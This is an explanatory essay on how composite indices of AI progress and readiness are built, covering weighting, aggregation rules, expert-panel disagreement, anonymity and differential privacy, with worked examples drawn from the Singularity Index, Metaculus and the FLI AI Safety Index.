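If the weakest AI system can finish 2-hour jobs and the strongest can finish 12-hour jobs, min-max scaling gives a system that can finish 7-hour jobs a score of 0.5. This method treats the gap between the weakest and strongest systems as equally important in every domain, even where all the systems are nearly equal. It is also sensitive to extreme values. If a new system can finish 52-hour jobs, the 7-hour system's score falls to 0.1 even though its performance hasn't changed.

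An index that rates only one object can normalise its scores by measuring the distance to a fixed reference point. The Singularity Index uses superintelligence as that point, but its panelists have to do the normalising in their heads. If an expert sets a stricter standard for 1.0 in autonomy than in computing power, the two domains are on different scales even though both run from 0 to 1.

The publisher may also need to use a nonlinear scale. The OECD's worked example is the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations ranking of countries. It measures telephones and electricity on a logarithmic scale because they matter more in the early stages of a country's technological progress than later. The publisher faces the same choice when deciding whether to measure the longest job AI can do in hours or in doublings.

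*Weighting* determines how much each domain counts. The OECD regards all weights as value judgements, however they are chosen, including the equal weights that most composite indices use. Weighting indicators equally can also weight domains unequally. If one domain has ten indicators and another has four, averaging all fourteen gives the first domain two and a half times the weight of the second.

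The two usual rules for combining domain scores x with weights w that add up to 1 are:

arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

In a weighted arithmetic mean, the weights determine how much a gain in one domain offsets a loss in another. If reasoning has a weight of 40 per cent and autonomy 15 per cent, a rise of 0.1 in reasoning cancels a fall of about 0.27 in autonomy. The OECD points out that people usually think of weights as measures of importance instead. An expert who considers reasoning the most important domain may not accept that trade-off.

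The last step is to vary the earlier choices and see how the total changes. *Uncertainty analysis* shows how far the total could vary, and *sensitivity analysis* shows which choice causes most of the variation. Both are only useful if the publisher tries the alternatives a reasonable critic would propose. A publisher who only moves the weights by a percentage point or two will nearly always find the index robust.

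### When one domain is far behind

*Compensability* is the degree to which a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. Suppose that AI scores 0.9 in four domains and 0.1 in the fifth:

| Rule | Original total | Total if the 0.1 rises to 0.2 | Total if one 0.9 rises to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

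The arithmetic mean rises by the same amount whether a given gain is in a strong domain or a weak one. The geometric mean rises far more when the gain is in the weak domain, and the minimum depends only on the weakest domain's score.

In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme replaced the arithmetic mean in its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, with a geometric mean, so that a country could no longer fully make up for poor schooling with high income. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that, under the new formula, an extra year of life counted for much less in poor countries than in rich ones. A geometric mean rewards gains in the lowest component so heavily that, where income is very low, gains in health and education count for less.

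Claims about general intelligence are about breadth, so an index used to support them needs a rule that penalises gaps. If the claim is that AI can do everything an educated adult can, only the minimum domain score is suitable, because one missing ability makes the claim false. But the minimum is a poor measure of progress, since AI could climb from 0.2 to 0.9 in four domains while the index stayed at 0.1 because of another domain. The geometric mean seems better for an index that people will follow from quarter to quarter. The AGI score from Hendrycks and his colleagues is an arithmetic mean, so GPT-5 could do well despite scoring zero on long-term memory storage.

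One practical argument for the arithmetic mean is that a company can pay a person to do the part of a job that AI can't, so a system with one large gap may be almost as useful as a system with none. But an index justified this way measures usefulness to employers, and its publisher should describe it that way.

For risk, the right rule depends on how the harm would come about. If the five scores describe separate routes to catastrophe, such as a cyberattack or an engineered virus, a single route is enough to cause one. The low score is then little reassurance, and the maximum, 0.9, describes the danger better than any average.

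If catastrophe instead requires five things to go wrong together, the low score matters a great deal. When each score is the probability that one thing goes wrong given that the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is their product, about 0.07. The arithmetic mean, 0.74, would be much too low in the first case and far too high in the second.

A geometric mean also needs a true zero, which few AI scales have. Suppose one system scores 0.2 and 0.8 in two domains and another scores 0.4 in both. Their geometric means are both 0.4. If the publisher moves the zero back to an earlier date and every score rises by 0.1, the first system's geometric mean becomes 0.52 and the second's 0.50. The gap between their arithmetic means does not change. A zero in any of the five domains also makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are.

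### Domains first or experts first

A publisher can pool the experts within each domain and then combine the domains, or combine each expert's domains and then pool the experts. Suppose three experts score two equally weighted domains:

| | Reasoning | Autonomy | Expert's own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Expert 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expert 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

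Combining the panel's median score for each domain gives a total of 0.8, while the median of the experts' own totals is 0.5. The two figures differ because two of the three experts each think that AI has one serious weakness, but they disagree about which. Taking domain medians removes both weaknesses, so the 0.8 is consistent only with the third expert's view of AI.

Legal scholars call a similar puzzle the doctrinal paradox. Suppose a court of three judges can hold a defendant liable only if a contract existed and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts only the first point, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts both. A majority accepts each point, but two of the three judges would not hold the defendant liable.

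If both stages use arithmetic means, the order doesn't matter, provided that every expert scores every domain and the weights are the same for everyone. Both orders then give 0.63. With medians, combining each expert's domain scores first seems better for a headline about distance to superintelligence, because each total reflects one expert's overall view. The spread of the totals then shows how much experts disagree about overall progress. However, readers can't reproduce the headline from the published domain medians, and some will suspect a mistake. Publishing the results of both orders would avoid this. When experts score only the domains they know, the publisher doesn't have complete totals and must pool the scores within each domain first.

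### The Singularity Index's five domains

Caruso gives reasoning the largest weight, ahead of capability trajectory, autonomy, recursive improvement and infrastructure. The score excludes his two "overlays", one for governance and containment and one for strategic competition and the spread of AI.

Leaving the overlays out of the headline number gives them a weight of zero. This suits an index of distance to superintelligence, since a new treaty would not make any system less capable. Readers who want to know how dangerous the situation is would also need the overlays, and would have to combine them with the headline number themselves.

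In his July 2026 announcement, Caruso doesn't give numerical weights, say who set the weights, or specify the order of combining. He asks for criticism of the choice of domains, their weighting and the aggregation method. The public reading was still preliminary at that point.

The most obvious criticism is *double counting*, where two domains partly measure the same thing. Suppose a company doubles its data centres. A panelist may raise the infrastructure score because there are more chips, and the capability trajectory score because more chips should mean faster progress. If each domain has a weight of 15 per cent, the added chips can count towards up to 30 per cent of the index.

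Makers of country rankings often check for double counting by calculating correlations between indicators. In an e-business readiness index described by the OECD, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88. That could justify giving the pair less weight, but the two indicators measure different activities, and the OECD thinks the decision should depend on what each indicator means as well as on the statistics.

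The test is harder to apply to the Singularity Index because it scores only one object, global AI, rather than dozens of countries. Q16 PBC could calculate correlations across panelists, but an expert who is optimistic about everything will score two domains high even if they are unrelated. It could instead ask panelists whether they would raise their score for capability trajectory if computing power doubled and nothing else changed. If most say yes, the two domains should share a weight or be merged.

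### The AGI Readiness Index's eight questions

Metaculus deals with overlap when it chooses its questions. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) reports that participants argued about which questions were correlated at the workshop where they proposed and cut questions for the AGI Readiness Index. The participants then set the weights by each distributing ten points among the questions, and eight questions emerged as the most informative.

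Two of these tied for first place. One concerned legislation on third-party audits, transparency and compliance with responsible scaling policies, which are AI companies' own rules about the safeguards they need before developing or deploying more capable AI. The other concerned a public list of AI safety incidents.

The index runs from −100 to 100. Its author gives each question a weight for how informative it is and decides whether a "yes" should raise or lower the total. The index is the weighted average of the forecasts. Hickman doesn't print the conversion from probabilities to this scale, but the simplest one that fits her description is:

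index = 100 × Σ wᵢ dᵢ (2pᵢ − 1)

Here pᵢ is the forecasters' probability of a "yes", wᵢ is the question's share of the total weight, and dᵢ is 1 if a "yes" is good for readiness and −1 if it is bad.

Two component questions show how this works. In June 2026, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier laboratory on safety research in January 2030* put the chance at 11 per cent, which contributes −78 before weighting. *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (Metaculus user sandman, 2025) is about outside tests for dangerous abilities, so a "yes" presumably counts against readiness. The forecast rose from 60 per cent in October 2025 to 75 per cent by June 2026, so the question's contribution fell from −20 to −50. If the question had an eighth of the weight, that change alone would have lowered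 the index by almost four points.

Metaculus shows the weights and current value on the index's page. The June figures for these two questions suggest poor readiness, but other components may be more encouraging. Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025), which covers the same subject as one of the workshop's two favourite questions, had a forecast of 58.5 per cent in October 2025.

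The arithmetic mean has an advantage here that it lacks in most indices. Every question should have a definite answer by 2030, so today's reading is a forecast of the final one. The expected value of an arithmetic mean is the mean of the expected values, even if the answers are related, so forecasters can consider each question separately. With a minimum, they would also have to estimate how the answers are related. Suppose an index has two questions, each with a 50 per cent chance of a good answer, and scores 1 only if both turn out well. The expected score is 0.25 if the answers are independent and 0.5 if they always match.

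The disadvantage is full compensability, meaning that high scores on some questions can completely offset low scores on others. A reading of 0 could mean that all eight questions are at 50 per cent, or that four good outcomes are certain and four others are certain not to happen. A world with excellent incident reports and no working oversight of the most dangerous models could therefore look moderately well prepared. The questions also still overlap. If Congress required third-party audits, the score on the legislation question would rise and an unevaluated release would become less likely, so the same law could move the index through two questions.

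Changing the set of questions can also move the index when nobody's opinion has changed. Metaculus announced another question, about a global treaty to distribute the benefits of AI, but its list of indices showed eight questions for this index in July 2026. If the existing eight had equal weights and averaged 0, and forecasters gave the treaty a 5 per cent chance, adding it as a ninth question would lower the index to −10.

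### The AI Safety Index's six domains

The Future of Life Institute calculates a different kind of total because it grades nine companies and can compare them. The Summer 2026 edition of its index uses 37 indicators in six domains, with no fixed weights within a domain. For Risk Assessment, for example, each reviewer reads the evidence on indicators such as bug bounties and external testing, decides what matters most, and gives the company one letter grade. The institute converts the letters into numbers, averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then weights the six domains equally. It has to average within domains first because reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise.

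| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
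| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The conversion follows the American grade-point system, where a D- is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0. Rising from an F to a D- therefore adds more than twice as many points as rising from a D- to a D. The index also appears to round overall scores down to a letter grade. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 for a C+, and received a C, down from a C+ in the winter edition.

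Because the domains have equal weights, an indicator counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten, so if reviewers treat the indicators within a domain equally, each one in Existential Safety counts two and a half times as much as one in Information Sharing. The institute may well want this. If all 37 indicators counted equally, Information Sharing would make up 27 per cent of the total and Existential Safety only 11 per cent.

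Reviewers are free to weigh indicators as they like, which makes good use of their knowledge but hides part of the calculation. If one reviewer gives a company a B and another gives it a D, they may disagree about its conduct or only about which practices matter. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between this freedom and consistency.

Some indicators also overlap. One of the ten in Information Sharing is whether the company completed the institute's survey, which Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Not completing it could also lower a company's grades in other domains, because reviewers have less evidence to assess. Comparisons with earlier editions need care too, because the institute added two indicators to Current Harms in this one, for major safety incidents and military use. A company's grade there could fall without any change in its behaviour.

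Compensability matters most when the index combines domains. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information helps offset its D+ in Existential Safety, but publishing a good description of a model does not help anyone control it. If the total were the lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. A geometric mean would do little better at telling those six apart, because if an F counts as zero, they would all score zero, including Meta, which now has a D+ overall.

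### Are the weights arbitrary?

Critics of composite indices, whom the OECD calls "non-aggregators", prefer to stop at a good set of separate indicators. Their main objection is that the weights are arbitrary. No experiment can establish that reasoning deserves 40 per cent of an intelligence index rather than 30, so a publisher can change the overall score by choosing a different weight that nobody can prove wrong. The OECD decided not to combine its own AI indicators into a total. Supporters of totals respond that a single figure attracts the press, and through it policymakers, more than nine separate ratings do.

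That is a reason for having a total, but it doesn't make any particular set of weights less arbitrary. A better reply is to publish the domain scores, so that readers who dislike the weights can use their own. Finland and Japan had similar totals in the Technology Achievement Index, 74 and 70, but Finland scored 19 for patents and 100 for university enrolment in science, while Japan scored 100 for patents and 36 for enrolment. Readers with those figures can see that the two countries need different policies. However, most people will only ever see the total.

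A publisher can also take the weights from the panel. Metaculus gave each participant ten points to divide, a version of what the OECD calls *budget allocation*. The OECD thinks this method works best with no more than ten or twelve indicators, because dividing points among more is too taxing. The method replaces one person's judgement with a group's, but the group may be only as representative as its recruitment allows. Participants also tend to give opinions about how important each domain is, while the formula needs rates of exchange between domains. For an arithmetic mean, the publisher could ask how much reasoning would have to improve to make up for a fall of 0.1 in autonomy. An expert who answers that no improvement would be enough has rejected the formula, and the publisher would benefit from learning this before publication.

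Panel weights should then stay fixed for several waves. Otherwise the index could rise because the experts changed their minds about what matters, even if they thought AI had not advanced. Hickman accepts that weights may be "vibes-based" and hopes readers will disagree with them.

The most convincing reply is to show how much the total changes under other weights. Suppose the Singularity Index's panel gave 0.8 for reasoning, 0.7 for trajectory, 0.5 for autonomy, 0.2 for recursive improvement and 0.8 for infrastructure. These scores are invented, as are the weights:

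| Choice | Total |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.60 |
| Reasoning 40%, the others 15% each | 0.65 |
| Recursive improvement 40%, the others 15% each | 0.50 |
| Trajectory and infrastructure averaged into one domain, then four equal weights | 0.56 |
| Equal weights, geometric mean | 0.54 |
| Minimum | 0.20 |

A publisher can generate alternative weights at random. The OECD describes a simulation that draws a random weight between 0 and 1 for each indicator, divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1, and repeats this 10,000 times. With these five scores, most of the resulting totals would lie between 0.5 and 0.7. If the headline rose from 0.60 to 0.62 in the next quarter, the rise would be small compared with the effect of the weights on the level, but it could still be real. If no domain score fell and at least one rose, the total would rise under any set of positive weights,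 and the publisher could report this.

By the same reasoning, some rankings in the AI Safety Index depend on the weights and others don't. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's. No reasonable weights would change the order of these four companies. The institute reports that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, but both it and Anthropic have a C+ there, so OpenAI could come first only if that domain had almost all the weight.

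Lower in the ranking, the order depends on the domain weights. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rank above xAI largely because of Current Harms, where they each have a C- and xAI has an F. Without that domain, xAI's letter grades would average 0.54, Alibaba Cloud's 0.48 and Z.ai's 0.34.

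## Publishing disagreement without revealing who said what

Publishers often print a band around an index's single number. The ten invented scores from earlier (0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95) have a median of 0.475, and the middle half of them runs from 0.35 to 0.60. A band with those limits shows *disagreement*, which is how far apart the experts' best guesses are. Most readers take such a band for a margin of error, but it doesn't show *sampling error*, which is how much the reading would have differed if the publisher had asked ten other people with the same qualifications. It also doesn't show the experts' *own uncertainty*, which is the range in which each of them thinks the right answer could fall.

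Asking 100 experts instead of 10 would cut the sampling error by about two thirds. The experts would probably disagree as much as before, and each would be just as unsure.

If all ten experts answer 0.5, and each adds that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 because nobody knows how hard the remaining problems are, their disagreement is zero. An index that reports only the median and the spread, as Caruso plans to do, would print 0.50 with no band, and readers would think the experts were sure. Conversely, ten experts who are each certain of a different number can produce a wide band.

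### Can disagreement stand in for uncertainty?

Economists used to treat disagreement among forecasters as a measure of uncertainty, since many surveys asked only for a single figure. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1992), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, a reprint of their 1987 article, had better data. From 1968, a quarterly American survey had asked professional forecasters for a single figure and also for the chances, out of 100, that the result would fall in each one-point interval. Zarnowitz and Lambros took the 80 people who had answered at least twelve times and compared the two kinds of answer for 1969 to 1981. The figures are standard deviations in percentage points:

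| Forecast | Time left in the target year | Disagreement | Forecasters' own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of national output in current dollars | About 1½ quarters | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| | About 4½ quarters | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| | Average of four horizons | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Inflation | About 1½ quarters | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| | About 4½ quarters | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| | Average of four horizons | 0.54 | 0.84 |

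Disagreement was usually smaller than uncertainty, so using it to measure uncertainty would have made the forecasters look more confident than they were. It also varied much more from year to year. When disagreement rose by one point, uncertainty rose by only about 0.2. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.28 to 0.76 depending on the forecast and horizon, and none of these figures is based on more than 13 years of data. Zarnowitz and Lambros warn that their samples are small, but most of the correlations were positive, so disagreement does seem to be a weak sign of uncertainty.

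They suggest that the weakness may arise because forecasters are most afraid of making an eccentric mistake when the future is hardest to predict, so they pay more attention to one another and their forecasts converge. This is a conjecture, but it would apply at least as well to AI researchers.

In later research on the euro area, however, disagreement proved a poor proxy for uncertainty, according to *Twenty years of the ECB Survey of Professional Forecasters* (de Vincent-Humphreys, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2019). That paper reviews research on a survey the European Central Bank (ECB) has run since 1999, which also asks for both single figures and probabilities. *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* gives a plausible explanation for this finding. A forecaster's distance from the others varies mostly with events, while her own uncertainty depends mostly on who she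 is, since some people habitually give wider ranges than others.

People can also drop out because they are unsure. López-Pérez found in *Does Uncertainty Affect Non-response to the European Central Bank's Survey* that fewer forecasters reply when economic uncertainty rises, and that those who feel less certain seem less likely to reply. An AI panel could therefore look more confident after a confusing quarter because its least certain members didn't answer.

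To measure uncertainty directly, the publisher can ask each panelist to add a low and a high value to each score, then print the average width of those ranges next to the spread. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, already reports uncertainty and disagreement separately. According to its *Timelines of Policy Actions and Communications*, it began publishing histograms in November 2011 of how uncertain its policymakers felt compared with the previous 20 years. In January 2012 it added the *dot plot*, a chart with one unnamed dot for the interest rate that each policymaker thinks appropriate.

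### Four ways to report the spread

A publisher can choose among several displays, which answer different questions:

| Display | Result for the ten scores | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Quartiles, the limits of the middle half | 0.35 and 0.60 | Disagreement |
| Histogram with bars 0.2 wide, starting at 0 | 0, 3, 4, 2 and 1 experts | Disagreement, including any separate camps |
| Average of the experts' own distributions | Standard deviation of 0.29, if each expert's own is 0.20 | Disagreement and own uncertainty together |
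| Bootstrap interval for the median | About 0.35 to 0.62 | Sampling error |

To average the distributions, the publisher turns each expert's range into a probability curve and takes the mean height of the curves at every point. If each expert's score is the mean of her own curve, the result follows a simple rule:

variance of the average curve = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their scores

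For the ten scores this gives 0.040 + 0.042 = 0.082, and the square root is 0.29. For the panel whose members all answered 0.5, the second term is zero but the first remains, so the band doesn't vanish. However, fitting the curves takes judgement. In the AI Impacts surveys, each researcher supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability, and an analyst must choose a curve to go through them.

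A *bootstrap* estimates sampling error by reusing the scores. A computer draws ten scores at random from the panel's ten, allowing repeats, and takes their median. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the medians. This interval is close to the quartiles here, so the two are easy to confuse, but with 100 experts the interval would be much narrower and the quartiles would hardly change. The bootstrap also treats the panel as a random draw from all qualified people, which a group of volunteers is not, and it can't detect an error that the whole panel shares.

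Quartiles are compact, but they can conceal a split. Compare two panels:

- 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.80, 0.85
- 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95

Both lists have a median of 0.50 and quartiles of 0.20 and 0.80. In the upper list, nobody scores between 0.30 and 0.70, so the headline figure matches no panelist's view. The median is also unstable. If the expert at 0.30 changes her answer to 0.70, the median jumps from 0.50 to 0.70, while the mean rises only to 0.54. A histogram would have shown readers the gap that makes this possible.

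The Federal Reserve's policymakers split in a similar way in June 2026. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* that nine of 18 expected to raise interest rates that year, eight expected to hold them and one expected a cut. Three of the nine expected a single quarter-point rise, so the median fell between no change and a quarter-point rise, a level nobody had projected. The 19th policymaker, the chairman Kevin Warsh, had declined to submit a projection. His would have moved the median to either no change or a quarter-point rise.

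### Why panels withhold names, and what readers lose

A histogram shows every score without showing who gave it, and most panels want to keep the names private. A researcher whose institute depends on a donor with AI investments might worry about her job if she answered 0.2 under her own name. A government adviser who answers 0.9 may be quoted in alarming headlines, and one who answers 0.1 may look foolish after the next model release. Publishing names could also encourage experts to give similar scores, because being wrong along with everyone else does little damage to a reputation. Some people exaggerate when their answers are public, so anonymity might reduce extreme scores as well as clustering.

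People may also find it harder to change their minds in public. Warsh opposes the dot plot, the Federal Reserve's chart of policymakers' interest-rate projections, partly for this reason. He told senators that policymakers hold on to their published forecasts for longer than they should, according to ECO's *A nova Fed de Warsh* (2026). The dots carry no names, so his objection applies to anonymous projections too.

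Anonymity makes panelists less accountable. Readers can't check whether the person who answered 0.95 has an interest in the answer, ask her to defend it, or see that she has given the same answer for three years regardless of events. They also can't compile her record on questions that later turn out to have a right answer. This is a particular problem for the Singularity Index. Caruso could criticise Masayoshi Son for moving his date for superintelligence because Son had made both predictions under his own name, but readers couldn't see an anonymous panelist do the same for the same reasons.

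A publisher can recover some accountability by naming panel members without attributing scores to them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists its participants in an appendix, which lets readers judge the panel's expertise and look for missing viewpoints. Caruso lets each panelist choose whether to be named, so readers may see only part of the panel.

An index can also name its panelists later. Madigan's (2016) staff memo, *Proposed Change to Schedule for Release of Individually Attributed SEP Projections*, describes how the Federal Reserve released its policymakers' projections under code numbers after five years and planned to release the names after ten. Madigan recommended releasing the names after five years as well, but only for projections made from March 2016 onwards, because policymakers had made the earlier ones under the ten-year rule. An AI index could agree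 on a similar delay with panelists before their first wave. Most panelists would have less to fear from an old score than from a current one, and historians would eventually know who had said what.

### How published figures give scores away

Leaving names off the scores doesn't guarantee confidentiality. Suppose the ten experts' mean is 0.50, and the publisher's list of members shows that one of them has left before the next wave. The other nine don't change their scores, and the new mean is 0.45. Anyone can then work out the missing score:

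10 × 0.50 − 9 × 0.45 = 5.00 − 4.05 = 0.95

If the nine who stayed had each raised their scores by 0.02, the same calculation would have given 0.77, so ordinary changes of mind provide some protection, though least in quarters when scores barely change. A publisher can accidentally remove this protection by calculating the change only from people who answered both waves. This method stops departures from moving the index, but it means reporting the earlier mean of those nine people, 0.45, next to the 0.50 already published. Readers can then calculate the score of the person who left exactly, however much the others have changed theirs since.

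The median reveals much less. It was 0.475 with all ten experts. If any of the five highest scorers leaves, it falls to 0.45, and if any of the five lowest leaves, it rises to 0.50. An outsider who sees it fall learns that the expert who left was in the upper half, but not whether their score was 0.50 or 0.95. This is a good argument for the Singularity Index's use of the median.

The lowest and highest scores are the worst figures to publish. A range of 0.20 to 0.95 reveals two people's exact scores, and readers may easily guess who gave the 0.95 if one panelist writes a newsletter about imminent superintelligence. If she leaves and the top of the range drops to 0.70, the change confirms their guess and reveals the next-highest scorer's exact answer. Under the rule used here, the quartiles of a ten-person panel are also two people's scores, but outsiders will find it much harder to connect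 a score near the middle with a name.

A small subgroup's answers can be exposed even when the publisher withholds its mean. Suppose two of the ten panelists used to work at AI companies and answered 0.45 and 0.95. The publisher prints the mean for the whole panel, 0.50, and for the other eight, 0.45, but not for the pair. Readers can still calculate the pair's total, because 10 × 0.50 − 8 × 0.45 = 1.40. The former employee who answered 0.45 can then subtract that answer and learn that the other answered 0.95. To hide one subgroup's figure, the publisher therefore has to withhold enough of the other figures to prevent this calculation.

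Readers can identify people from their written reasons without any arithmetic. Madigan notes that some policymakers mentioned their own Federal Reserve district in the text accompanying their projections, some gave their code numbers aloud in meetings that the Federal Reserve later transcribes, and others described their outlook in detail in speeches. Once outsiders had identified enough of them, they could identify the rest by elimination. AI experts could be identified in similar ways, because they also give talks and write blog posts, often with favourite examples. A publisher can paraphrase the reasons and print them separately from the scores, but readers then can't tell which score an argument supports.

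### What existing surveys release

Large economic surveys publish much more than the Singularity Index intends to. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which now runs the American survey that Zarnowitz and Lambros used, releases every panelist's forecasts under a code number. The Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that each published survey names its recent contributors but never links a name to a number. The ECB's *Background on the survey of professional forecasters* describes a similar quarterly release of full, anonymised answers. V-Dem, the democracy project, also publishes its experts' individual ratings under code numbers and keeps their names confidential, because some experts could be in danger at home.

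The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tells participants in its *AI and the Next Global Order* survey that it may show their estimates as anonymous points in an interactive chart, and that it won't name anyone without explicit permission.

| Survey or index | Members' names | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Fed survey | Recent contributors listed | Every forecast, with a code number for each panelist |
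| ECB survey | Known to designated ECB staff | Every forecast, anonymised |
| Federal Reserve dot plot | Public officials | Every rate projection without a name; attribution years later |
| V-Dem | Confidential | Every expert's ratings, with code numbers |
| CFR survey on AI | Only with permission | Combined results, possibly with anonymous individual estimates |
| Singularity Index | Each panelist chooses | Median and spread |

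A *stable pseudonym* is a code number that stays the same from wave to wave. It lets outsiders follow one forecaster for years, measure her accuracy and check whether she changes her mind, without learning her name. The Philadelphia Fed also uses the same number for all of a panelist's forecasts, so researchers can see whether the people who expect high inflation also expect high unemployment. The dot plot doesn't show how each policymaker's economic forecasts relate to the interest rate they favour. Saphir reports that policymakers themselves consider this a flaw.

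Pseudonyms need careful records of who holds them. The Philadelphia Fed's *Caveats on Using the Individual Identification Numbers* warns that in the survey's early years one number may have belonged to several people in turn, since some forecasters apparently drop out for a long time and then return. When someone changes jobs, the staff decide whether the forecast belongs more to the person or to the firm, and assign the number accordingly. For an AI panel, the number should probably follow the person.

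The greater danger is that identifying a panelist once reveals all of their scores. If panelist 7 disappears from the data in the same quarter that a well-known professor leaves the list of members, readers can link the professor to every score panelist 7 gave. The ECB's survey receives about 55 responses a quarter, as de Vincent-Humphreys and colleagues report, and several people may join or leave at once. In a panel of ten, a member who leaves will often be the only one to do so that quarter.

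### Protecting a panel of ten

The Singularity Index's main safeguard is Caruso's promise that no reading will go public until at least ten qualified people have answered. If this applies to every wave, it would have stopped the publisher in the example from printing a mean for the nine remaining experts. But it wouldn't protect an expert who left a panel of eleven. If the example had an eleventh expert who scored 0.50, the mean would still be 0.50. When the expert at 0.95 left, the mean would fall to 0.455, and readers could recover the missing score by subtraction, since 11 × 0.50 − 10 × 0.455 = 0.95.

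It is also unclear whether the rule covered the preliminary July 2026 reading, because Caruso called the pool small but did not say how many people were in it.

Rounding makes subtraction less precise. If the publisher rounds both means in the original example to two decimal places, an outsider can only conclude that the person who left scored at least 0.855, which is still a serious leak. If it rounds to one decimal place and 0.45 becomes 0.5, any score from 0 to 1 is possible. But the index is then too coarse to follow, since a rise from 0.54 to 0.56 appears as a jump from 0.5 to 0.6, and a rise from 0.56 to 0.64 doesn't appear at all.

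*Differential privacy*, which computer scientists developed in the 2000s, replaces these rules of thumb with a guarantee. The publisher adds random noise to the result, in such a way that changing any one person's score can't make any published result much more or less likely:

P(result with her score) ≤ e^ε × P(result with any other score in its place)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 1, changing one score can multiply the probability of a result by at most 2.7. To protect a mean, the publisher can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the furthest that one person could move the mean, divided by ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, one of n experts can move the mean by at most 1/n, so:

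scale of noise = 1 / (n × ε)

and 95 per cent of the time, the noise is smaller than three times this scale.

| Experts | ε | Most results fall within | Largest change in the probability of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | ±0.30 | 2.7 times |
| 10 | 15 | ±0.02 | 3.3 million times |
| 150 | 1 | ±0.02 | 2.7 times |
| 339 | 1 | ±0.01 | 2.7 times |

With ten experts and reasonable protection, a true mean of 0.50 could easily be published as 0.25 or 0.75, which would make the index useless. Reducing the noise to ±0.02 would make the privacy guarantee almost meaningless. The protection also weakens with each release. For an expert who takes part in four quarterly readings at ε = 1, the total is ε = 4, which means that expert's answers could change the probability of any set of published results by a factor of up to 55. Publishing separate results for five domains would raise the total further.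 With a panel of 339, the size Murphy and colleagues describe, the index would still be useful despite the noise.

With only ten experts, the publisher therefore can't offer both detailed results and a mathematical guarantee of anonymity, so it has to protect them by releasing less. It could print the median, the quartiles and the average width of the experts' own ranges, and leave out the mean, the extremes and all subgroups. It could also report in words whether the panel had split into camps. Caruso has asked readers which further "cut of the data" would be useful to them. With a panel this small, he should refuse most requests, including those from paying customers.

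## How far one event should move the index

The publisher of an index has to decide when to change the figure and by how much. The longest record of such decisions comes from the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has changed 27 times since 1947 without a formula.

### The Doomsday Clock

The artist Martyl Langsdorf chose a clock for the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to convey urgency, according to the University of Chicago. She set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because the position "suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. Every later setting of the Doomsday Clock is therefore a shift from a starting point that didn't measure anything.

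The Doomsday Clock's hands first moved in 1949, from seven minutes to midnight to three, after the Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb. In the following decades, they generally moved back when the superpowers signed arms treaties or cooperated, and forward when another country tested a bomb or talks broke down. They were furthest from midnight, at 17 minutes, in 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in their long-range weapons.

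The Science and Security Board now sets the clock after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. Rachel Bronson, then head of the Bulletin, says in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* that experts on each danger debate the issues together. She calls the result "a judgment by experts who work on this, day-in day-out".

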